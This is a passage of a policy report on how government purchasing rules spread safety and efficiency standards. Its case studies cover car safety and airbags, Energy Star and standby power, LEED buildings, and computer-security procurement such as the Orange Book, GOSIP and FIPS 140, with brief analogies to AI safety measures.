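The 1966 Act created a highway safety agency, later called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and gave it very little time to set standards. The agency issued its first ones at the start of February 1967, less than five months after Johnson signed the Act. NHTSA's *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter answering a question about those standards, explains that Congress had told the agency to base them on existing ones as far as possible. The agency drew mainly on GSA's standards, which manufacturers had been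 preparing to meet for more than a year, and on a list that the manufacturers drew up themselves.

Bunch and Kubacki traced the origins of the 22 original standards they list and found that 16 came at least partly from GSA's, including those on brakes, lights, mirrors, door latches, fuel tanks and steering columns. GSA's purchasing standards, which covered 0.7% of the market, were therefore a basis for most of the first standards covering all of it. Siegmann and Anderljung describe this blueprint channel between countries, but here it worked between two agencies of the same government.

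The copying was easier because much of the text required little that was new. Manufacturers already fitted windscreen wipers to every car and had agreed on a common sequence of gears for automatic gearshifts. Arch Doty, who monitored safety standards for the manufacturers' association, later rated nearly all the original rules as good or better. But the companies went to court over another rule that came from GSA, on protecting occupants from the car's interior, and the safety agency then rewrote it with them. Without GSA's list, the agency would have relied more on the manufacturers' proposals and on the voluntary standards of the Society of Automotive Engineers. The first national rules might then have been somewhat weaker, though the industry had already softened GSA's list before it came out.

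The move from purchasing to law also changed the type of standard. The Senate committee's report on the bill, which Albaum quotes, described GSA's requirements as "primarily design standards" and said the national ones should be performance standards. Manufacturers had been asking for this since at least 1959. A national law that required a particular device could stop anyone from selling a better one, whereas a buyer's requirement limits only its own purchases. The steering column rule is an example of a performance standard. It limits the force on the chest to 2,500 pounds when a body strikes the column at 15 miles per hour, and manufacturers can choose how to meet that limit. Bunch and Kubacki describe the rule as a rewrite of GSA's own standard, so the two types may have differed less than the committee suggested.

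### How GSA lost its lead

In early 1966 GSA was already planning tougher demands for 1968 models, including headrests to prevent whiplash, rear-window defoggers and lights to mark the sides of the car. As with the earlier devices, GSA's headrest standard was developed into a national one, which came into force a few years later. But of 20 later standards that Bunch and Kubacki list, only two came from GSA, the one for headrests and a new version of the brake rule. By then the highway safety agency had hired its own staff and begun to write its own rules.

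GSA was also becoming a customer that carmakers could do without. Congress had capped the price of a government sedan at $1,500 in the late 1950s and had not raised the cap since. Walberg (1968), in *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*, reported that dealers were paying manufacturers more than $1,900 for cars of the same size. When GSA asked for bids on 3,177 sedans in early 1968, only American Motors replied, instead of the usual three or four companies. Ribicoff suggested that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler were quietly boycotting the government. Walberg, who wrote for company fleet managers, blamed the cost of federal safety rules and thought the companies had no sensible alternative.

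National standards had taken effect in January 1968, so the companies could not save money by building less safe cars for other customers. They refused to sell to GSA because of the price. In the earlier model, M had fallen to almost nothing, because a car sold to GSA earned at least $400 less than the same car sold to a dealer. If GSA had still been ahead of the law and asking for new safety equipment, it would have had no way to persuade three of the four big manufacturers to supply it.

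In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, urged GSA to start setting advanced standards again. GSA had stopped setting standards above the legal minimum, and a purchasing rule adds nothing once the law requires the same of every car. The Board wanted GSA to hold its own cars to higher standards than the law required, and to grade and label cars for safety. The transport department could then learn from the government fleet before it raised the legal minimum, and might show the same grades to private customers. GSA and the department had agreed in March 1967 to cooperate, and the Board thought the Roberts Act already gave GSA the power it needed.

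### The order for 5,000 Tempos

Airbags appealed to safety researchers because they work without any action by the occupant, and few Americans wore their seat belts. John Hetrick filed a patent for an airbag in 1952. Ford and General Motors worked on the idea in the late 1950s but dropped it. General Motors later sold some cars with airbags in the mid-1970s. The government first proposed requiring automatic restraints, meaning airbags or belts that fasten themselves, in 1969. It issued, delayed and rewrote the rule over the next decade, and the Reagan administration repealed it in 1981 before it took effect.

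Supporters of airbags then turned to the government as a customer. In 1982 Nader urged Gerald Carmen, the head of GSA, to buy some cars with airbags. GSA and NHTSA later ordered 5,000 cars with driver's-side airbags. Only Ford bid, and it supplied 1985 Tempos, which were small, fairly cheap family cars.

This time the government paid for the safety feature. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a review by Congress's auditors, put the extra cost to NHTSA at about $1,050 a car, or $5.25 million for the order. Supporters expected mass production to bring the cost of airbags for the entire front seat below $300, so the government was probably paying much more than the equipment would cost later. The auditors found that NHTSA could treat the project as research and that the project would not give Ford an unfair advantage. They also said that 5,000 cars were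 too few to give statistically significant evidence about injuries. The project could still show whether a manufacturer could produce airbags, whether they worked reliably in daily use and whether drivers would accept them.

The Defense Department took 300 of the 1985 cars, and GSA bought another 1,500 Tempos with airbags in 1987. The federal agencies had, in effect, opened a production line that insurers could also order from. Travelers, Allstate, State Farm and USAA, which had a direct interest in fewer injuries, ordered Tempos for their own staff, and Ford began to offer the airbag as an option on the Tempo and its sister model, the Topaz.

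The airbags performed well. Vernon Roberts's *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (1989) covers the Tempos and 539 state police cars that NHTSA had paid to fit with airbags. The airbags had deployed in 167 crashes, in which fourteen drivers and two front-seat passengers had moderate or serious injuries and nobody was hurt more severely. The agency knew of no case of an airbag failing to deploy as designed. Two inflated for no reason, both in parked, empty cars, and the makers then changed the designs. The only death occurred when a Tempo hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 miles per hour, and the crash destroyed the car's electrical system before the sensors could act.

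This was good evidence that airbags worked reliably but weaker evidence that they saved lives. NHTSA had no matched group of drivers without airbags, some of whom would also have walked away from their crashes, and the most violent of the 167 crashes involved a change in speed of only about 25 miles per hour. The fleet had airbags only on the driver's side, so it could not have revealed the danger of passenger airbags, which later injured and killed some children and small adults. A buyer's trial tests a product on that buyer's users, and the federal employees driving these cars were not the people most at risk.

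### The 1984 rule and Chrysler's change of mind

Meanwhile, the government was bringing the regulation back. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the repeal had been unlawful. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984), issued that July, required automatic restraints in all new cars from September 1989, and in a growing share of each company's cars before then. The rule would lapse if states covering two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring seat belt use. Many states passed such laws, but enough of these laws failed to meet the federal conditions that the requirement survived.

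The Tempos' safety record cannot have influenced this rule, because Ford did not start delivering the cars until October 1984, but the cars could have influenced what manufacturers did next. By July 1987, airbags had gone off in 112 crashes involving cars from the two government fleets. Backaitis and Roberts (1987), in *Occupant Injury Patterns in Crashes with Airbag Equipped Government Sponsored Cars*, found that 103 of the drivers had minor injuries or none.

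Chrysler announced in February 1988 that it would make driver airbags standard on six models, the first of the three big American companies to do so on any model. Its chief executive, Iacocca, formerly of Ford, had written in his 1984 autobiography that he had been speaking out against airbags for almost twenty years. Nader's side credited GSA, arguing that the federal order got Ford started, Ford's airbag option put pressure on its rivals, and Chrysler tried to get ahead of them all.

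The 1984 rule explains part of this more simply. Chrysler had to put some kind of automatic restraint in all its cars by September 1989, whatever GSA had bought. But the rule also allowed automatic belts, so something else must have led Chrysler to choose airbags, and there were several possible causes besides the government's Tempo order. A New York law required insurers to cut premiums by at least $50 a year for cars with airbags. Mercedes already fitted driver airbags as standard, and had made most of the nearly 300,000 cars on American roads that had them in early 1988. The federal government had bought 6,800 Tempos, equal to a little over 2% of that number.

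The Tempo order showed that airbags made sense in a cheap car, which Mercedes could not do. It also had Ford design, build and service them when no rule required it. That fits the idea that a small buyer can pay for the first development and prove that a standard is achievable. The size of the effect is much harder to judge, because Ford might have developed airbags for the 1984 rule anyway, perhaps a year or two later. It seems very unlikely that the order alone would have put airbags in every American car, since the companies Albaum describes kept opposing a requirement until the early 1990s, when driver airbags turned out to attract customers.

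### How airbags reached other countries

Albaum gives those customers most of the credit for the final step. The American rule did not specify airbags, and airbags beat automatic belts because buyers thought them safer. Airbags then spread quickly in Canada, Australia and much of Europe. These countries regulated cars heavily in other respects, but Albaum says airbags spread there because good experience in the United States led people to want them. Albaum was a director of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety for 18 years and an executive at an insurer that campaigned for airbags, and does not claim to be neutral. However, as an advocate of regulation, Albaum has little reason to exaggerate the market's role.

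If Albaum is right, airbags spread to Europe through a de facto spillover, and the cost of making separate versions hardly mattered. Manufacturers could easily have kept leaving airbags out of cars for Europe, as they had for years, but they added them because European customers would pay for them. W, the net cost of extending the safer product to everyone else, had therefore become negative. American purchasing and regulation had helped create the experience that persuaded those customers, but no foreign government needed to copy either.

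This route works better when the equipment protects the person buying it. Drivers who pay for an airbag are protecting themselves, and they can learn what it does from a news report about a crash. Exhaust controls and measures to prevent the theft of an AI model's weights mainly protect other people, so private customers have much less reason to ask for them.

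## Office equipment and buildings: measured effects of green purchasing

In the early 1990s many computer makers believed that customers did not care about electricity use, much as carmakers had once believed about safety. A specialist at one large manufacturer recalled that the company had considered a low-power mode for its main range, but the marketing department said not to bother. The US government then promised to buy only machines labelled under a government programme that required a low-power mode. By the end of 1994 all the major manufacturers had joined the programme.

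### The Energy Star label and the 1993 order

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its voluntary Energy Star label for computers in June 1992. Companies could put the logo on any model that met the requirement. Energy Star's *Product Retrospective* (2012) explains that shops stocked few efficient machines and customers had no way to recognise one, so manufacturers saw no demand.

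The performance standard required a computer or monitor to enter a "sleep" state after a period without use, drawing no more than 30 watts, about 70% less than in normal use. A computer with a built-in monitor could draw up to 60 watts in this state. Laptops were already starting to use similar features to save battery power. The retrospective gives no cost per machine, but it reports that by 1992 manufacturers saw weak demand as a bigger obstacle than the technology.

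President Clinton created some demand for Energy Star equipment on 21 April 1993 by issuing Executive Order 12845, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (Federal Register, 1993). Federal agencies had 180 days to ensure that all the personal computers, monitors and printers they bought met the Energy Star requirements. They could make exceptions if labelled equipment was unavailable, cost much more or did not suit their work, but had to report these purchases every year. Suppliers also had to ship machines with the sleep feature switched on. The federal government was the world's largest buyer of office equipment, and EPA estimated that the government spent more than $4.1 billion on computer hardware and software in a single year.

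Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues, in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power*, say that manufacturers paid little attention to the label until the order, and then joined "almost overnight". They did not want to lose federal sales, and they expected other buyers to follow the government. In October 1994 EPA announced that participation had grown from 150 companies to more than 500, which accounted for about 85% of US desktop sales. More than 2,000 models qualified by the end of that year.

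None of these figures gives the share of models that qualified. The 85% includes unlabelled machines from participating companies. The qualifying share was probably close to zero before the label, since desktop computers did not yet have power management, but it is unclear how far it had risen by 1994.

The order also does not explain the first labelled machines. *Asleep on the job*, an early account of the programme, reports that 18 firms, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, had signed up before the logo's planned launch in June 1993. Products went on sale that month, only two months after the order, so their makers must have started work on them before it was issued. The order better explains the rush of companies that followed. Harris and most of the co-authors worked for the Energy Department or a laboratory it funds, so they were not neutral observers of federal purchasing.

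A sleep feature saved energy only if people left it on. EPA later estimated that about 95% of office monitors were using power management, but only 25% of office desktop computers were. In 2007, fourteen years after the first order, President Bush had to order agencies to use the feature on their own machines.

Private companies could easily copy the government's rule by adding one line to a contract, with no testing of their own. EPA's *Purchasing An Energy Star Computer* encouraged them to specify Energy Star in all their computer purchases. Japan adopted the label for office equipment in 1995, and the EU signed an agreement with the United States in 2000 to do the same. These adoptions were an unusually mild de jure spillover, because manufacturers in those countries could still ignore the label.

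### The one-watt target

Many devices use electricity even when switched off. In the early 2000s, they typically drew 3 to 5 watts each. In 1997 Alan Meier, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, proposed a worldwide limit of one watt per device. *One Watt Initiative*, by Meier and Lebot, describes a plan in which half of all appliances would comply by 2005 and the rest by 2010, with each country choosing its own method. Japan's government put informal pressure on its electronics companies. The European Commission reached a voluntary agreement with makers of televisions and video recorders, but set the limit at 10 watts.

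The United States chose to use government purchasing to reduce standby power. President Bush became interested when a power-supply manufacturer with close ties to the administration showed him how much electricity familiar products wasted. Executive Order 13221, The White House's *Energy Efficient Standby Power Devices* (2001), required agencies to buy products that used no more than one watt on standby or, if none were available, those that used the least. The rule applied only where it was cost-effective and did not make the product worse.

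The Energy Department first had to find out which products complied, because manufacturers rarely published standby figures. It defined standby simply, as the lowest power a device uses while plugged in, and adopted a single test for every product. Manufacturers submitted their own measurements to a public database, which grew from 80 products in January 2002 to nearly 1,500 a year later. The department hoped that companies would compete once customers could compare their results. It relaxed the limit to 3 watts for desktop computers and 4 watts for fax machines because too few of those products could meet it. *Evolution of Energy Efficiency Programs Over Time* (Payne, Cheung and Fisher, 2014) reports that the desktop limit later fell to one watt.

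Harris and colleagues estimated that compliance typically added no more than $1 to the cost of a device, while an average saving of 3 watts was worth about $10 over six years. They found no systematic difference in shop prices between products with high and low standby power.

Their estimate of the spillover is much less secure. They forecast that, after five years, the order would save federal agencies 230 million kilowatt-hours a year and all US consumers nearly 4 billion, about 17 times as much. That forecast is now hard to check because, as Payne and colleagues explain, the department stopped collecting data on products outside Energy Star and so cannot compare Energy Star products with the rest of the market. The order's effect is also hard to separate from pressure elsewhere, because Meier and Lebot had already found the big international manufacturers working towards one watt two years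 before Bush signed it.

Congress later wrote both purchasing rules into statute, Energy Star in 2005 and low standby power in 2007. Some governments limited standby power in all equipment on sale, not just those the government bought. The EU set a general limit of one watt for household and office equipment from 2010 and half a watt from 2013, and BGR's *What Is The One-Watt Rule For Standby Electricity?* lists Australia among the places with a legal cap. Once the EU limits applied, the American purchasing rule added very little for a manufacturer selling the same machine in Europe and America.

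### What became of the label

The EU's Energy Star agreement expired in February 2018, and the two sides did not renew it. In the United States, the label has survived a plan to abolish it, which CBS News' *Trump administration plans to eliminate the Energy Star program after 3 decades* reported in 2025. The plan alarmed industry groups, including appliance manufacturers. In January 2026 Congress funded the programme and, for the first time, required the administration to spend the money, according to Facilities Dive. In March DOE and EPA (2026) agreed to move the programme to the Energy Department. More than thirty business groups, led by the National Association of Manufacturers, have since asked Congress to send the funding there too, according to 商傳媒's *美國逾30商業團體籲國會 能源之星計畫應直接資助能源部* (2026).

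This support fits Vogel's account of firms that lobby for a standard they already meet. Almost 90% of Americans recognise the logo, according to Michigan Public (2026), so a manufacturer with labelled products would lose a useful advertisement if the label ended. The dispute also slowed the certification of new products because EPA lost staff, which shows that a purchasing rule based on a label depends on someone to administer the label.

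### Green buildings in California

The history of Energy Star has no comparison group, because nobody can observe what the computer market of 1994 would have looked like without the federal order. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, found a better test in California, where some cities required green standards for their own buildings and many did not.

Most of these rules specified LEED, a certificate from the non-profit US Green Building Council. A building earns points for features such as efficient equipment or bicycle racks, and more points bring a higher grade. Architects, contractors and other professionals can become accredited in the standard by passing an exam. Simcoe and Toffel examined whether a rule covering only a city's own buildings led private developers to register more of their buildings for LEED.

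The cities with rules were already larger, richer and greener, so a simple comparison with other cities would mislead. The researchers sorted cities into groups by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a sign of environmental enthusiasm. They then compared cities with and without a rule inside each group, and dropped any city that had no match. That removed Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and San Jose, which were too large to compare with anywhere else, as well as Oakland and Berkeley. The remaining cities with rules no longer differed significantly from their matches in income, education or solar installations, although the researchers had not matched on any of these.

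They then did the same for cities that had no rule but bordered a city with one.

| | Cities with a rule | Neighbouring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Cities compared | 26, with 180 matches | 80, with 291 matches |
| Extra private LEED registrations per year | 2.1 (about 30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Extra accredited professionals per year | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

Each percentage is the yearly gain as a share of the average total per city for 2001 to 2008. The estimate of 9.2 professionals is less certain than the other three.

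The neighbouring cities help rule out some other explanations. A city that adopts a green rule may also give green private projects faster planning permission, but only within its own borders. Architects and contractors work across city borders, and the median distance from their offices to a building site was 28 miles.

Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock. Developers were reluctant to plan LEED buildings until local professionals understood the standard, and professionals had little reason to study for the exam until developers wanted such buildings. The rules guaranteed professionals some work on city projects. To test this explanation, the researchers looked at rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away, which should affect local developers only through the regional supply of professionals. Places with more of these distant rules nearby had more accredited professionals and, in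 turn, more private registrations. The test assumes the distant rules had no other connection with local developers, which may not hold if whole regions were becoming greener together.

The results did not support two other explanations. If city rules had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been stronger in greener cities. If they had worked by helping existing suppliers cut their prices, it should have been stronger in small cities with little competition. The effect was not stronger in either group of cities.

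Matching cannot remove every hidden difference between the 26 cities and their controls. When Simcoe and Toffel tracked each city before and after its rule, private registrations rose faster afterwards. The increase was not statistically significant in those cities, but it was in neighbouring ones. However, professionals in the neighbouring cities had already been gaining accreditation faster than those in the matched cities before the nearby rule took effect. They may have been preparing for a rule under public discussion, as the researchers suggest, or the area may have been moving towards green building anyway.

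The study also counts registrations, which show only that a developer intends to seek a certificate. It does not measure energy use, and other evidence that LEED buildings save energy is mixed. A purchasing rule can increase certification more than it improves the result that the certificate is meant to guarantee.

Similarly, an earlier study by Kenneth Corts found that more local filling stations began to sell ethanol where governments bought vehicles that could run on it. Later research has also looked at outcomes other than whether private buyers adopt the government's standard. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), for example, study green purchasing and corporate innovation in China.

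### Why private buyers followed

Manufacturers of office equipment had little reason to make a separate version for the government. They usually cut standby power by fitting a more efficient power supply, which was also smaller and lighter and could work on the different voltages used around the world. Selling one design in every market reduced the stock they had to hold. Keeping a less efficient model for private customers could easily have cost more than the dollar or less it saved.

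Energy Star and LEED also spared other buyers the work of writing a standard, but widespread adoption can make a poor standard hard to replace. Simcoe and Toffel warn that governments may commit a market to a standard that firms designed to head off stricter regulation. Another weakness is relying on manufacturers to report their own results. After a 2010 audit of Energy Star, federal officials worried about this practice, and the programme brought in independent testing.

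Private buyers also had a financial reason to follow the government. Low standby power cut their electricity bills, and several studies found that LEED buildings rented for 3–5% more than similar buildings, so government purchasing only had to get the market started. Many AI safety measures, such as protecting a model's weights, offer the customer no such financial return.

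## Computer security and networking: purchasing mandates that failed and one that lasted

Computer security is harder to verify than power use. A cheap meter can show whether a computer in sleep mode draws less than 30 watts, but no test can show that its secret files are safe from spies, because testers find only the weaknesses they think to look for. In 1983 the US government began grading the security of commercial computer systems so that its agencies could buy the better ones. Ordinary products gained some security features, but the most secure systems hardly sold. A later rule on network software failed outright, while a narrow rule on encryption has lasted for three decades.

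### The Orange Book

Computer security became a military problem in the 1960s, when time-sharing let several people use one computer at once. The armed forces wanted users with different clearances to share a machine without anyone reading files above their level. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how this came to look much harder than it had at first. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified US communications, thought a properly designed control program would probably cost no more than 10% extra. By 1972 an Air Force panel reported that official teams of attackers had beaten the security controls of every system they tried. The panel estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it could not safely mix users on one machine.

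The Defense Department at first paid researchers and contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s it switched to writing criteria that commercial manufacturers could meet in their own products. Manufacturers disliked this less than building to government specifications, according to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later led a security programme at Microsoft, and so has a stake in the arguments the paper describes.

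The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria came out in August 1983, and the US Department of Defense reissued them as a formal standard in 1985. People called them the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. They sorted systems into seven classes.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; the system met no higher class | – |
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
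| C2 | Individual logins and a record of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A more structured design and a search for hidden leaks | 6 |
| B3 | A small security core that evaluators can analyse fully | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof about the design | 4 |

The counts come from Lipner and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

An ordinary commercial system could meet C2. It had to make each user log in individually, let owners decide who else could read their files, keep a log for investigators, and prevent data from deleted files from appearing in new ones. From B1 upwards, the system had to enforce secrecy even if the user wanted otherwise. A program that had read a secret file could not copy its contents into a file that people with a lower clearance could open.

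A1 required much the same features as B3 but far stronger evidence that they worked. The manufacturer had to write the design in a formal mathematical language, prove that it agreed with the security policy, and look for covert channels, which leak information through side effects such as how busy a disk is. MacKenzie and Pottinger say that eliminating these channels altogether proved infeasible.

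### How an evaluation ran

A manufacturer submitted its system to the National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA. Evaluators from the government and federally funded research centres studied the design, checked the manufacturer's tests and decided which class the system met. Successful products went on a public list that agencies could buy from. The centre did not charge for its evaluators' time, but manufacturers had to pay their own engineers to prepare documents and answer questions.

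The manufacturers soon found they had misjudged what the criteria required. An early draft of the criteria had named RACF, IBM's security add-on for mainframes, as an example of C2. In 1984 the centre rated it only C1, apparently because it did not erase the data left by deleted files. IBM's engineers thought doing so would slow the machine too much, but a competing product did it and got C2 at about the same time.

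Other disputes were about what the Orange Book's words meant. The people who wrote it had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but different people carried out the evaluations. An online forum for evaluators and manufacturers collected more than 2,500 entries on questions such as whether the rules applied to operators with physical access to the machine. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security." Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 systems, although the criteria required little at those levels. To meet these demands, manufacturers hired people to write documents that their own developers did not use.

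A rating covered one version of a product, and commercial software changed faster than evaluators could rate it. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in 1996 and received a C2 rating for it in December 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 went on sale. Its earlier C2 rating, for Windows NT 3.5, applied only to a computer with no network connection. An agency that insisted on a rated product could therefore end up with an old version, or one whose rating did not cover use on a network.

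### Why the most secure systems had few buyers

The Orange Book expected manufacturers to start at C2, move on to B1 and then build highly secure systems. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had completed evaluations at B2 or above. Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer companies, cancelled its own high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and then gave it to a small security company rather than go on selling it.

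Lipner attributes this mainly to weak demand, including from the government. An agency could avoid buying a B2 system by giving every user the clearance needed for the most secret file on the machine, or by keeping separate machines for separate levels. The official who approved an installation could also accept the extra risk of a lower-rated system. These decisions worked much like waivers and left manufacturers without dependable orders to justify years of work.

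The products were also unpleasant to use. The Naval Research Laboratory tried the strict secrecy rules in a military message system and found the system almost unusable. For example, the ban on moving information to a lower classification repeatedly obstructs someone who reads a secret message and then writes an unclassified reply. Designers could exempt certain programs from the rules, but each exemption weakened the proof that the system was secure.

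MacKenzie and Pottinger call the US military the world's most important customer for computers since the 1940s, but Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to change how manufacturers built their products. Commercial customers had no use for secrecy labels, so a manufacturer could not recover the cost by selling the same system to banks. In the terms of the earlier model, C was very high and W was higher still, because the safer product was worse for everyone else. The sensible choices were to make a separate version for the government or to make no compliant product at all.

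### C2 by '92

In 1987 the government adopted a less demanding national policy, which required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The security centre promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Manufacturers completed 24 evaluations at all levels from 1984 to 1991 and 52 from 1992 to 1998, including 17 in 1994. Three-fifths of all the evaluations finished after 1992.

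The policy worked largely by default, because most manufacturers submitted their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation, and an agency would have found it hard to buy a commercial one that had not been evaluated. Private customers got the same product, so logins, file permissions and audit records reached people who had never heard of the Orange Book. This de facto spillover happened at the C2 level, where a separate version for government would have been pointless.

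It is less clear that the policy caused manufacturers to add these features. Lipner leaves open whether they would have done so anyway. They probably would have added most of them, since any company with many people on one system needs to keep their files separate, and Unix already had basic file permissions before the Orange Book appeared. The policy's contribution may have been to speed up the adoption of less popular features, such as detailed logs.

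### Europe and the Common Criteria

The American centre evaluated only products from American companies. Other governments responded by setting up their own schemes, and several European countries agreed on shared criteria called ITSEC. A company that wanted government customers on both sides of the Atlantic then had to go through two evaluations, which at first made selling abroad more expensive.

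The Common Criteria, an international standard from the late 1990s that grew out of a US military purchasing guide, replaced both systems. Commercial laboratories examine the products, national agencies issue the certificates, and member countries recognise one another's certificates up to an agreed level. Seventeen countries were conducting evaluations by 2014, and another nine accepted the results.

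The certificates were much weaker as evidence of security. Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory checks a product against a document that sets out the threats it should resist. The assurance level, from 1 to 7, describes how thoroughly the laboratory looked, not how hard the product is to attack. The company also chooses and pays the laboratory, often hundreds of thousands of dollars, which gives the laboratory some reason to be lenient.

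Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002. The requirements for it were written for systems whose users were well managed, not hostile, and likely to make only casual attempts, if any, to get around the controls. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet and infected many computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate was not false, but it was no help in judging whether the system could withstand that kind of attack.

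From the late 1990s, independent researchers made a business of finding flaws in commercial software, and buyers could use their results to check the certificates. Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. The member agencies eventually decided that the detailed examinations and their design documents had brought no benefit, and moved to narrower tests of particular security functions. In 2014 the American scheme said that broad evaluations of operating systems, which had been the Orange Book's main focus, were not worth their cost.

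Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, partly because it drew researchers into formal models and features that customers never used. The possible exception is the habit of international cooperation that came out of it. But mutual recognition of security certificates helps only if the certificates are good evidence of security, and for many years it let companies reuse weak results in more countries.

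### GOSIP and the network that agencies did not use

The US government's attempt to steer the market for network software was more ambitious. In the 1980s, machines from different manufacturers often could not communicate, and a customer who bought one company's network was stuck with it. To solve this, international standards bodies were developing a common set of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). From August 1990, the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP) required federal agencies to specify OSI when buying new networks or making major upgrades.

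GOSIP had support that the Orange Book lacked. Britain had its own version, and the European Community told public buyers to ask for international standards in computing. Large manufacturers had promised OSI products. If combined public spending could establish a technical standard, this was a very good opportunity.

OSI lost to the TCP/IP protocols, which already worked and still run the internet today. The Defense Department had moved its research network to TCP/IP in 1983, and the University of California at Berkeley included a version in its widely used Unix system the same year. Anyone could read the TCP/IP specifications for free, while the OSI documents were long, expensive and slow to arrive. The OSI documents also contained so many options that two conforming products could fail to communicate.

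A network is useful only if the people you want to reach are on it, so each new TCP/IP user made OSI less attractive to the next buyer. GOSIP couldn't overcome this because it governed what agencies bought, not what they used. An agency could satisfy the rule by buying equipment that supported both sets of protocols, then run only TCP/IP. Agency heads could also waive the requirement if it would harm the agency's work or cost too much. Manufacturers saw that the orders did not reflect real demand and had little reason to improve their OSI products.

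A federal panel recommended in 1994 that agencies be free to choose their networking protocols, and in 1995 the government withdrew the requirement. The Defense Department had paid for the development of TCP/IP, the protocol suite that won, and for Berkeley's work on it, then used the result itself. As with the airbags in the Ford Tempo, paying for technology that worked had more effect than a written preference for technology that was not ready.

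### FIPS 140

The purchasing rule that lasted, FIPS 140, is much narrower. This federal standard covers cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and protect the keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version in 1994 and began certifying modules jointly with the Canadian government the following year. The programme has since issued more than 5,000 certificates, compared with 76 evaluations under the Orange Book.

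A manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and sends a report to the two governments for review. Much of the test involves comparing results with known correct answers, such as giving an encryption routine a known key and text and checking the output digit by digit. The laboratory also checks how the module stores and erases keys, whether it detects its own faults and, at the higher of the four levels, whether it resists physical tampering. The test does not try to establish that the whole product is secure.

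One validated module can be used in many products, which spreads the cost. A company also has little reason to write a separate encryption library for government customers when the validated one works for everyone. NIST's *Modules in Process List* for 24 November 2026 includes modules from Google, Samsung and the French company Thales, as well as the encryption software in Apple's current operating systems, which ordinary customers also use.

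The same list includes a module from Hikvision, a Chinese maker of security cameras. US law has barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision's surveillance equipment since 2019, so the company presumably wants the certificate to reassure other customers. Payment-card rules have accepted FIPS 140 validation for the hardware that processes PINs. FIPS 140 also became the basis for an international standard, and Japan and South Korea run their own validation programmes.

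Agencies cannot waive FIPS 140, and NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. A manufacturer therefore cannot wait for an exemption, as it could under GOSIP. But the ban on waivers cannot be the only reason the standard succeeded, because FIPS 140 had already lasted eight years with much the same waivers as GOSIP when Congress removed them in 2002. Agencies and private companies needed encryption anyway, and the standard gave them a way to tell competent implementations from bad ones.

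Validation covers only the cryptographic module, so it can miss flaws in the surrounding software. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL software that let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of web servers. The flaw was outside OpenSSL's validated module, so a server using certified encryption could still be vulnerable. A widely copied standard can also spread a mistake. NIST had approved a random-number generator called Dual EC for use in validated modules, and dropped it in 2014 after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the NSA had built in a back door.

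### Waiting for a certificate

FIPS 140 validation has been slow, as Orange Book evaluation was. NIST began reviewing modules against the current version, FIPS 140-3, in 2022. *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by Corsec, a consultancy that helps companies through validation, reported that only 19 modules had completed the process by early 2024. Lawlor (2025), from a testing company, counted 236 modules with the reviewers and another 243 in testing in September 2025, and estimated that the programme had about 15 staff.

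Because agencies could not waive the rule, the programme relaxed its review. In 2024 it issued interim certificates that lasted two years instead of five. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, from another laboratory, says that these certificates offered less assurance because the review was less rigorous. If waivers are banned and slow certification leaves buyers with too few certified products, the people issuing certificates will come under pressure to approve more.

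The queue has recently become much shorter. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) recorded 295 modules in process on 28 June 2026, and NIST listed 182 on 24 November. Of the 12 listed as waiting for review, eight had been waiting less than four weeks. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting since 2025. Reviews still take time, and a few modules had been under review since late July or August.

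A year earlier, most of the delay came before review began. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that a security module from Amazon's cloud business, which joined the list in May 2025, waited 329 days for its review to start. The review and corrections then took only 48 days. One module can't represent the whole programme, but the split suggests that more reviewers would have reduced the delay more than a simpler test.

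Delay matters most when someone finds a flaw. A manufacturer can repair the software in a day, but the repaired version may need a new review, so the buyer must choose between the certified module and the safer one. Delay also causes problems when a new standard replaces an old one. Under NIST's timetable, modules validated to the previous version, FIPS 140-2, could be used only in existing systems after 21 September 2026. A company whose new certificate was late could lose sales even if nothing was wrong with its product. A queue this long would cause even more trouble for an AI developer that releases a new model every few months.

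### Software suppliers' own word

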